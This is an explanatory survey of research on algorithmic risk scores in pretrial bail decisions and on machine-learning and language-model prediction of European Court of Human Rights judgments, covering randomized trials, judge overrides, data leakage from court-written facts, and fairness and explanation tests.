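A judge knows far more about a defendant than a short checklist records, but the extra knowledge helps only if she uses it well. Researchers have tested this mostly in bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial on a promise to return, must first deposit money with the court (cash bail), or must stay in jail. She usually weighs the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime. Researchers can later check records of whether a released defendant did either, so they don't have to rely on another judge's opinion to evaluate her decision.

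In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool may predict well but still do worse than judges, and even a tool that predicts better than judges won't improve their decisions if they ignore it.

### How well the scores predict

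The usual measure is the AUC, which Wang and colleagues also used. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people, so it doesn't require a cutoff for "high risk", but it also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct. A score that overstated everyone's risk by half would have the same AUC as an accurate one.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of three earlier reviews:

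| Tools reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine tools used in sentencing | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine, only studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 68 studies from 13 countries (averages) | 0.66 for any offense, 0.72 for violent and 0.74 for sexual offenses |

The scores therefore have modest predictive power. The figure of 0.42 is worse than guessing, but the range is narrower in larger studies, which suggests that chance explains some of the extremes. Very few of the studies reported calibration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust predictions of missed court dates more than predictions of rearrest, because courts record absences regardless of how heavily police patrol the defendant's street.

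A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of color. The 11 studies mostly tested predictive parity, the measure that COMPAS's maker defended, so they could easily have missed unequal error rates like those ProPublica found.

### Judges working alone

Without a risk score, judges rely on their own judgment, which research has found to be prone to error and bias. In experiments with written cases, judges and jurors have let irrelevant numbers sway their estimates, ignored base rates, and treated people from groups other than their own more harshly. Studies of court records that use random or nearly random assignment of cases have found signs of bias against other groups and of leniency toward women. Asylum judges differ greatly in how often they grant claims,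 even when cases are assigned at random.

Some of the variation reflects judges' values rather than mistakes. A strict judge may accept jailing more harmless people to release fewer dangerous ones. But judges also use less information than they believe. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a 2001 experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how about three quarters of the participants decided.

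In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) gave an algorithm only defendants' mug shots and found that the photographs accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. The photographs' share of the total variation is smaller, because much of it is not predictable. The extra information a judge has therefore includes things that should not count, such as a defendant's appearance.

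### Comparing judges with a model in New York

Comparing a model's predictions with judges' decisions is hard because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, records show how many of the 70 missed a court date, but not how many of the other 30 would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Released defendants with similar files may be a poor guide to how the 30 would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed the 30 for something the files omit, such as a gang tattoo. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that the missing outcomes also hamper tests of whether an algorithm discriminates by race.

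Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues got around much of the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by using the way New York City assigns judges. Each case goes to whichever judge is working in the courtroom that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. The 2017 working paper of the same title describes the method. They used records of 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013 and trained a model on defendants' criminal history, current charge and similar facts, but not race. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so "crime" in the main results means failing to appear.

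The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. These stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the 12 percent of defendants the model rated riskiest, but only a third came from that group. Their extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, while using the model to choose the same number of extra detentions could have reduced missed court dates by 20.1 percent.

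This comparison starts with the defendants lenient judges released and only adds detentions, so it doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. It would still be misleading if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that the files don't show. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues used outcomes from the lenient judges' cases to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were about right, which is evidence against that possibility.

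The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the court ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases those with the lowest risk first. In the published version, the court could either reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as before, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime, but it could not achieve both in full.

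The simulation releases some people whom the judges had jailed, so it depends on guesses about their outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar files, and found broadly similar gains even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the files left out. They also assumed that judges would follow every recommendation, but acknowledged that only a trial of the algorithm could show what judges would really do.

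Compared with New York's judges, the ranking could also reduce the share of jailed people who are Black or Hispanic while lowering crime and the number of people jailed. This does not show that the model is free of bias. Past arrests still influence its predictions, even though it is trained to predict missed court dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in the order of this model's predictions would have produced better results than the judges did. This supports the idea behind Laqueur and Copus's review scheme, that a model of a court's usual practice can filter out one judge's mood or hunch. The judges also made consistent mistakes, tending to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious.

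Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred would have improved outcomes. Whether replacing all their decisions would help depends on how one weighs crime against detention.

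### The Wisconsin trial

The New York study could not show what happens when real judges receive a score. Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the published points score that Wang and colleagues compared with their own models. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. Each fact is worth a whole number of points, and the totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime. A separate flag indicates a risk of violent crime.

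A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation. Local officials such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders agree on what the table recommends for each combination of scores (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). The same scores can therefore lead to different recommendations in different counties.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as the first in the field to test how a risk score affects judges' decisions. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In every case, she had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

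The early results cover 1,891 first arrests. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which the researchers knew for both groups:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without payment | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
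| PSA recommended cash bail, judge did not impose it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended release, judge imposed cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges would have made most of the decisions that agreed with the PSA's recommendations without seeing them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that figure matches the agreement rate among judges who had not seen it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. The share of cases in which judges imposed cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2 percent without the PSA to 25.6 percent with it.

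To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to count two kinds of error. A judge can release someone who then misbehaves, which the records show, or impose bail on someone who would have behaved without it, which they can't. Random assignment solves this. Let TN be the share of defendants whom judges release without payment and who then behave, and FP the share who must post bail but would have behaved without it. TN + FP is the share of all defendants who would behave if released without payment, and on average it is the same in both groups. Therefore

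FP(with PSA) − FP(without PSA) = TN(without PSA) − TN(with PSA).

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. If judges without the PSA release 600 people who then behave, and judges with it release 620, the PSA has prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, though nobody can tell which ones.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also found no significant change among white defendants, non-white defendants, men or women. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues suggested that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. They presented the result for women and men as only suggestive.

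The PSA alone would have been harsher than the judges. In the cases where judges did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36.5 percent of the time, and the judges imposed it 25.2 percent of the time. The PSA did not decide any cases in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its error rates. Even so, they found that it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an LLM, and it too was harsher than the judges. Part of the PSA's harshness may come from Dane County's table, since officials there could have reserved cash bail for higher scores.

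### Why better advice may not change outcomes

The trial's final report covers all the cases through 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it and reports that the PSA affected the court's decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the court released 45 percent without payment when it had seen the score and 58 percent when it had not. Yet 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group committed new crimes, compared with 27 percent in the other group, which was not a statistically significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

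Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to post a small sum. The other 95 percent would act the same way in either case, so even perfect predictions would do little to help judges prevent misbehavior through their bail decisions.

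This result is consistent with the New York simulation, which had a more complex model and compared release with jail. People who post bail can still skip court, unlike people in jail. But the result does show that an accurate risk score can be the wrong tool. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the judge does not intervene, but the judge also needs to know whether intervening would change anything.

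*Triage Score* draws on a newer randomized trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They released 18 percent of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA, and 24 percent when they did. Utah judges decide from the file alone, with no hearing or lawyers present, which may give a recommendation more influence. Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends largely on how harmful one thinks unnecessary bail is. The Utah result makes it hard to generalize from Dane County about how harsh the PSA is or how much it influences judges.

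Other evidence on whether scores change outcomes is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts and agencies adopted risk tools. The reviewers judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias.

### When judges override the advice

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received a pretrial score and often overrode it. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share, which separates a judge's skill from leniency. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

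Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They were only about six people, since the sample had 62 judges according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but their results show that a judge can add something useful.

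The better judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release. Letting judges depart from a score therefore helps only with some judges, and it can also reintroduce bias.

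Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges have received a risk score since 2003. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of their work, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. Departures linked to age, marital status and employment tended to shorten sentences, while those linked to race meant longer sentences for Black defendants. That is consistent with bias, although judges may also have considered facts missing from the data.

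A defendant's wealth can also affect how judges respond to a risk estimate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, a paper on medical algorithms, describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones.

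Uneven use of risk scores can widen a racial gap even when no individual judge treats the groups differently. Wang and colleagues describe Stevenson's earlier research in Kentucky, where racial disparity in release appeared to grow after courts adopted risk scores. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. But judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and the statewide result favored white defendants.

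### Do judges rely on the scores too much?

Many legal scholars fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough thought. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of it in the research so far. Judges often override scores, and in Virginia the score's influence shrank over time. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If Angelova and colleagues are right, most judges in the city they studied relied on the algorithm too little.

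This is good evidence that judges don't automatically obey a risk score, but it is weaker evidence about AI in courts generally, because the careful studies cover a handful of places, nearly all American, and mostly simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working system based on advanced machine learning, which Pennsylvania's parole board used. A judge in Dane County could read the nine facts behind the PSA on the same printout as the recommendation and easily form her own view of them. A ruling drafted by an LLM contains much more for her to accept or reject, so a randomized test of such an assistant in Pakistan is a better guide to the risk that judges will defer to it than any bail study.

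## Predicting violations at the European Court of Human Rights

A judgment predictor, unlike a bail algorithm, can learn only from the court's own record, so its results depend heavily on which of the court's documents it uses. Much of the evidence on this comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes its judgments online along with some documents from earlier in each case. In at least 27 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride surveyed, researchers tried to predict this court's decisions.

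### What the court decides and publishes

The court hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all come from individuals, who must first have tried the national courts. For example, a prisoner might complain that his cell is so cramped that it breaches Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The court decides whether the state violated each article at issue and can award compensation if it did.

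Most applications to the court never reach a judgment on the merits. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, nearly all in decisions by one judge sitting alone, and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Researchers can't read most of the rejected applications, so their models learn from a small and unusual selection of cases.

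If an application looks serious enough, the court may "communicate" it to the government concerned by sending questions and a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. In a Hungarian case from 2014, the court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The judgment often follows years later.

The court's judgments have a fixed order. They begin with the procedure and the facts, including the relevant national law, then give the parties' arguments and the court's reasons, and end with the outcome. Because these parts have headings, a program can easily extract the facts section and use the outcome as the label.

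### From word counts to hierarchical BERT

Aletras and colleagues published the first systematic attempt to predict this court's decisions from text. They collected 584 cases: 250 on Article 3, 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). The court had found a violation in half of the cases under each article, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

They turned each case into numbers in two ways. They counted how often it contained each of the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, and they grouped sequences that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics". A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learned a weight w for each feature x and added everything up:

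s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

A positive total means "violation" and a negative one "no violation". Training chooses the weights that best separate the two kinds of case.

Predictions using the best combination of features were correct 79 percent of the time on average. Accuracy was about 76 percent with the factual background alone and 62 percent with the legal arguments alone. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The comparison is shaky because 360 of the 584 cases had no section of legal argument.

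Later research also cast doubt on the 79 percent accuracy figure. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that similar methods were less accurate on larger datasets. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) notes that the 2016 input still contained some of the court's own arguments that referred to the outcome. An earlier study by members of the same team corrected this and averaged 75 percent accuracy over nine articles of the Convention.

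Word counts ignore most of the order in which things happen. BERT, an early language model, takes context into account, but it can read only 512 word pieces at a time, and the facts of a Strasbourg case often run to thousands of words. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, got around the limit with a hierarchical version:

1. BERT reads each paragraph of the facts separately and turns it into a list of numbers, hᵢ.
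2. An attention mechanism gives each paragraph a weight aᵢ and combines the paragraphs into one representation of the case, h = Σ aᵢhᵢ.
3. An output layer converts h into a probability of violation, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts all three steps together, so a paragraph about a broken rib can end up with a large weight and one about the applicant's date of birth with a small one.

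Chalkidis and colleagues trained models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018, using about 11,500 cases in total. Hierarchical BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for an SVM and 0.40 for always predicting the more common outcome. Ordinary BERT, which was given only the beginning of each case, scored 0.17.

Predicting which articles were violated was much harder. Hierarchical BERT's F1 was 0.60 when Chalkidis and colleagues pooled the predictions for all articles, which gives more weight to common articles. Its F1 was 0.09 on articles with fewer than 50 training examples.

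*LexGLUE*, a set of legal language tests by Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), made the Strasbourg task a standard benchmark. Its version of the task has 11,000 cases in date order, 9,000 for training, and covers only ten articles. In Task A, models predict which articles the state violated, and in Task B, which ones the court considered. The models add a second network that adjusts each paragraph's representation based on the others. They then keep the highest value in each position across all paragraphs and calculate a separate probability for every article, so they can predict several violations or none for a case.

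The best macro-F1 was 0.65 on Task A and 0.75 on Task B. Articles with few training cases remain a problem. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, count 4,704 training cases labelled with Article 6 but only 41 with Article 9, which protects freedom of religion. A model trained on these cases therefore has very few examples of successful religious freedom claims.

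In Task B, a model predicts which articles an applicant is complaining about, but the applicant already knows this. Medvedeva and colleagues therefore doubt that the task has any practical use. They think the realistic question is whether the state violated a given article.

### What language models achieved in 2025 and 2026

LLMs can attempt the task without any training on Strasbourg cases. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports that seven openly available models reached between 48 and 89 percent accuracy on a simplified yes-or-no version with 30 cases. A small Qwen model scored highest, ahead of a larger Qwen model and a model with 70 billion parameters. Each case moves the score by about three points, so the ranking may be largely due to chance. These figures are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores on the full *LexGLUE* task.

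Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, looked more closely at one stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked it to predict the outcome and write a legal assessment for recent cases on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, and scored 22 of them. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 17 cases with two of the three prompts and in 18 with the third. Answering "violation" every time would also have been correct in 17.

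The written assessments were better than the predictions suggest. In Article 10 cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with expression and, if so, whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 usually went through all four steps without being told to. Three senior law students compared each step with the court's reasoning and gave the model an average of 3.95 out of 5, or 4.45 when the prompt explained the steps.

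GPT-5.4's reasoning was rated about the same whether or not it predicted the outcome correctly, averaging 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones. One weakness was practical judgment. In a Turkish case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages, a point GPT-5.4 missed.

The test favored the model in some ways. Raina and colleagues gave it the list of earlier cases that the court had cited and asked it to put them in the right places. About half of the judgments may also have been published before the model's knowledge cutoff in August 2025. Even so, 22 cases on one article are too few to show how well LLMs in general can predict this court's decisions.

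In a much larger study, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) predict how much money the court will award for suffering and other intangible harm, for which it has no published formula. They assembled 14,575 judgments and tested models on the 2,897 most recent. Predicting the same typical award every time gave an average error of about €11,000. The best model, a set of decision trees using facts such as the country, the articles violated and the length of the violation, had an average error of €9,900. The best result from prompting an LLM was an average error of €10,800, and the models tested included GPT-5.4.

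LLMs may work better when combined with a trained classifier. In *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025), Chi, Wang and colleagues used a classifier to shortlist three articles, then an LLM to choose among them by comparing each with the facts. This beat the other methods they tried on Strasbourg and Chinese cases.

### The deciding court writes the facts

Nearly all of these systems use the facts section of the judgment whose outcome they are supposed to predict. The court writes this section, selecting the facts that matter to the legal question as it sees it. If the judges think a case depends on a late medical examination, the section will probably describe the examination in detail. A lawyer advising the applicant two years earlier can't use this text because it hasn't been written yet.

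Aletras and colleagues conceded in 2016 that the court might tailor the facts to an outcome, but argued that the problem was limited because the court mostly takes its facts from national judgments, has to write neutrally, and produces an account that the parties seldom dispute. Medvedeva and McBride are less reassured. They point out that facts emerge during litigation, as each side answers the other and witnesses change their stories, so the final account can differ greatly from what anyone could have written at the start.

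Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference in 2021 by training and testing the same kinds of model on the same cases, once with the facts from the final judgment and once with the summary and questions the court had published when it communicated the case. The table gives the macro-F1 for each test year, with models trained only on earlier cases.

| Model and text | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
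|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical BERT, final judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical BERT, earlier document | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SVM, final judgment | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SVM, earlier document | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

In the best-known comparison, from 2019, hierarchical BERT scored 0.92 on final judgments and 0.64 on earlier documents. It was right in 65 percent of cases using the earlier documents, compared with 58 percent for always predicting a violation. The 2019 gap was the widest, while the gap in the previous three years was 16 to 18 points. In 2020, the model's score on final judgments fell sharply, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not find out why.

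From 2016 to 2019, hierarchical BERT, the more advanced model, beat the SVM by 5 to 13 points on final judgments, but the two were never more than two points apart on the earlier documents. Much of the apparent progress in predicting the court's decisions may have been progress in classifying text written by people who already knew the outcome.

Some of the drop occurs simply because the model has less relevant information. The earlier document gives only the applicant's side, while the final judgment also draws on the government's reply. The earlier document's shorter length does not seem to be the reason, because the SVM did about as well as before when Medvedeva and colleagues cut the facts in the final judgments to that length.

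Evidence from another court helps separate the two causes. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using case summaries that an LLM had written from the judgments. They identified 200 three-word phrases that might reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". A model trained on just these phrases, 4 percent of those available, outperformed human experts who had read the same summaries.

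Removing the 200 phrases before training hardly reduced the full model's macro-F1. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments contain useful information besides the giveaway phrases, and that researchers should clean them before use. But the cleaning is imprecise, since two legal reviewers agreed on only 73 percent of a sample of phrases, and it cannot restore facts that the judge left out.

### Classifying past judgments and forecasting new ones

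Medvedeva and colleagues propose calling it classification when a model works out the outcome from text written after the decision, and forecasting when it uses only text that existed before. Most papers call both tasks prediction. *LexGLUE* tests on later cases than it trains on, but its task is still classification because the facts of its test cases come from their own judgments.

Of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride surveyed, 12 meet this standard. They covered nine courts and reported accuracy of 56 to 79 percent. Papers using unsuitable data often reported more than 90 percent, including 98 percent for the Strasbourg court. Only seven of the 12 based their predictions on text. The best of those seven reached 75 percent on Strasbourg's communicated cases, and a later study with similar data got 65 to 68 percent.

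The 79 percent came from a study of asylum decisions that improved its predictions by adding data on the weather and news trends. Asylum seekers have reason to worry if the weather helps predict their cases.

Medvedeva and McBride argue that *LexGLUE* and similar Chinese and Indian datasets do little or nothing to help forecasting, however much models' scores on them improve. They accept training on judgments but insist that the test data contain nothing taken from the judgments being predicted. The safest test is to predict the outcomes of pending cases and wait for the court to decide them.

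*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website of the same name that makes predictions from communicated cases and later shows them beside the actual decisions. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that the site's predictions rest on a partial account of each case. The system also can't help someone who is still deciding whether to apply, because the court has not yet written a summary of their case. That person has only their own account and perhaps some national judgments, usually in their own language. Medvedeva and McBride therefore want developers to say who will use a system and at what stage, and to test it on the documents that person would have.

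They make three demands on an explanation that accompanies a prediction:

- The explanation must be grounded in law, so highlighted words are not enough.
- It must concern a prediction of a future judgment. An explanation of a case the court has already decided adds little to the reasons in the judgment.
- Someone must have checked by a suitable method that the reasoning is sound.

In 2023, they knew of no system that met all three. They consider legal grounds essential for people without a lawyer, who could not otherwise make sense of a prediction, but only desirable for lawyers, who should give clients their own reasons.

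GPT-5.4 comes closer to meeting these demands than the older models. Its assessments apply the law on Article 10, and Raina and colleagues had law students check them. But the facts came from finished judgments, so the second demand remains unmet. Readers also cannot be sure that the written reasons produced the prediction, because OpenAI does not reveal the model's full internal reasoning.

### What the court's account can hide from a fairness test

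Chalkidis and colleagues tested their 2019 models for bias by replacing names of people, places and organizations with general tags, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION". Hierarchical BERT's macro-F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.80, which the researchers took as a sign of possible bias. Most of the other models changed less. Medvedeva and colleagues would keep the place names when predicting this court's decisions, because some countries repeatedly violate particular rights and the judges know which country is involved.

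Whichever view is right, the test can find only bias that depends on something in the text. Suppose two men complain to the court that police beat them, and both submit a medical report. The first judgment describes the injuries, the date and the doctor's findings. The second records only that the applicant alleged ill-treatment. The court finds a violation in the first case and none in the second. A model trained on many such cases learns that documented injuries point to a violation, which seems reasonable.

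Now suppose the court more often gives the short version when the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority. The model will predict fewer violations for that minority, and the usual tests will not show why:

- Equalized odds holds if the model reproduces the court's decisions, as with any perfect copy.
- A counterfactual test changes the second man's name, but the medical report is still missing, so the prediction stays the same.
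- Occlusion cannot remove a sentence that the court never wrote.
- Demographic parity reveals the lower rate of predicted violations, but the text makes it look as if the minority simply brought weaker cases.

This is an inference from how the datasets work. The Strasbourg studies compare documents from different stages of a case and do not measure whether the court describes some groups' evidence less fully. The court often relies on national judgments, but that would not rule out less complete descriptions, since a national court may already have left out evidence such as a medical report.

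Checking this would require documents from outside the judgment, ideally the original applications and their supporting evidence. Researchers could start with the dataset that Medvedeva and colleagues released, which links communicated cases to their judgments, and test whether details in the earlier summary are missing from the judgment more often for some applicants than for others. But the court writes that summary too, so the comparison would not reveal evidence left out of both documents.

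### Using classification to study the court

Medvedeva and colleagues still see value in classification. A model that classifies past judgments can help show which facts and arguments go with which outcomes across more cases than any lawyer could read. It might also identify decisions that don't fit the usual pattern, some of which may point to bias.

Among the topics with the largest weights in the 2016 study, one about long prison sentences pointed toward no violation of Article 3, and one about governments failing to carry out national court judgments pointed toward a violation of Article 6. Both match well-established case law, although nobody had given the program any legal rules. Not every topic made sense. One reflected the court's habit of deciding cases about a death under Article 2, the right to life, without examining Article 3 separately.

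This kind of research can legitimately study court-written facts, as long as nobody treats them as a neutral record of what happened. For example, researchers cannot use them to determine whether judges respond more to facts than to law, because the judges may have chosen the facts to suit their legal conclusion.

Anyone can look up the outcomes of these cases, so predicting them has no value except to show which parts of the text the model relied on. An SVM's weights show this fairly directly. Hierarchical BERT provides only its attention weights, which Chalkidis and colleagues considered far from a justification that lawyers could trust. Later researchers working on the same court's cases have compared models' explanations with passages marked by experts and tried to reduce bias.

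## Do explanations reveal bias? Experiments on human rights cases

Many judgment predictors can show which passages of a case influenced them. If a model highlights the applicant's nationality, an auditor has good reason to suspect bias. But highlighting relevant facts, such as a beating and a medical report, doesn't show that a model is fair. It could highlight the medical report in two cases and still give the applicant from one group a lower chance of success. Explanations can miss this kind of bias because each usually covers one case, and detecting unfairness between groups requires comparing many.

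Researchers have rarely examined the connection between fairness and interpretability in legal AI. Of the 40 papers on explaining legal models that Resck and colleagues surveyed, only five discuss the ethics of explanations. Cases from the European Court of Human Rights are well suited to studying this connection because lawyers have marked the relevant passages in some of them.

### How a model learns to select paragraphs

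Rather than explain predictions afterwards, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, trained a model to choose some paragraphs of the facts and base its prediction on those. The model predicted which articles the applicant accused the state of violating, which is easier than predicting the court's decision. It works in three steps:

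1. A small version of BERT turns each paragraph into a list of numbers, and further layers adjust each list in light of the other paragraphs.
2. The model gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1. It sets zᵢ to 1 if paragraph i scores above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
3. It multiplies each paragraph's numbers by zᵢ, which erases the paragraphs it did not select, and predicts the articles from the rest.

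So far, nothing stops the model from selecting every paragraph. Training therefore adds a penalty,

Lₛ = |T − (1/N) Σ zᵢ|,

where N is the number of paragraphs and T is the share the model should select, here 30 percent. The best version had a further penalty that pushed the model to predict better from its own selection than from a random one.

This version's F1, pooled over all articles, was 0.73 with the full text, 0.71 with only the selected paragraphs and 0.56 with only the others, so the selection contained most of the information needed for the predictions. But it is not a perfectly faithful explanation, because the adjustment in step 1 can carry information from erased paragraphs into selected ones.

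To measure plausibility, Chalkidis and colleagues had a lawyer with experience of the court mark the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. For each case, they compared these with the same number of the model's top-ranked paragraphs. On average, 54 percent matched, compared with 35 percent for random selection.

Some of the mismatches show that the model had learned to treat mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for a complaint of torture or inhuman treatment, even without concrete evidence of either. The researchers found no demographic bias when they read the selected paragraphs, but they warned that it could still be hidden in the numbers that represent each paragraph. If a paragraph about a police beating also mentions that the victim is Roma, its selection does not show which detail the model used.

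### Removing words that give away the outcome

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a more basic problem in the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues had released in 2019. The court had rejected about 2,600 of the 7,100 training cases as inadmissible on formal or procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, and the dataset labels these cases "no violation". In nearly all of them, the facts begin with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Full judgments give this information in a section that the dataset leaves out.

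As a result, the word "represented" appears in 68 percent of the cases labeled "no violation" and 17 percent of the others. When the researchers inserted it into the facts of a case with a violation, models changed their prediction to "no violation". Paragraph numbers also indicated the outcome, because the facts start at a higher number in full judgments. One model's macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.51 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases. Hierarchical BERT's 2019 score of 0.82 on this dataset may therefore partly reflect the layout of the court's documents.

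To find more such words, Santosh and colleagues trained small decision trees, which predict the outcome using up to three successive checks on the words in a text. They removed the words the trees had used, trained new trees, and repeated the process. An expert on the court then decided which words could play a part in legal reasoning. She rejected "represented", "national" and "lawyer", among others. In a version of the task that covered individual articles, she also rejected "religious", because the word alone doesn't show whether a restriction was lawful. Another lawyer might have kept it, since religion is central to some complaints.

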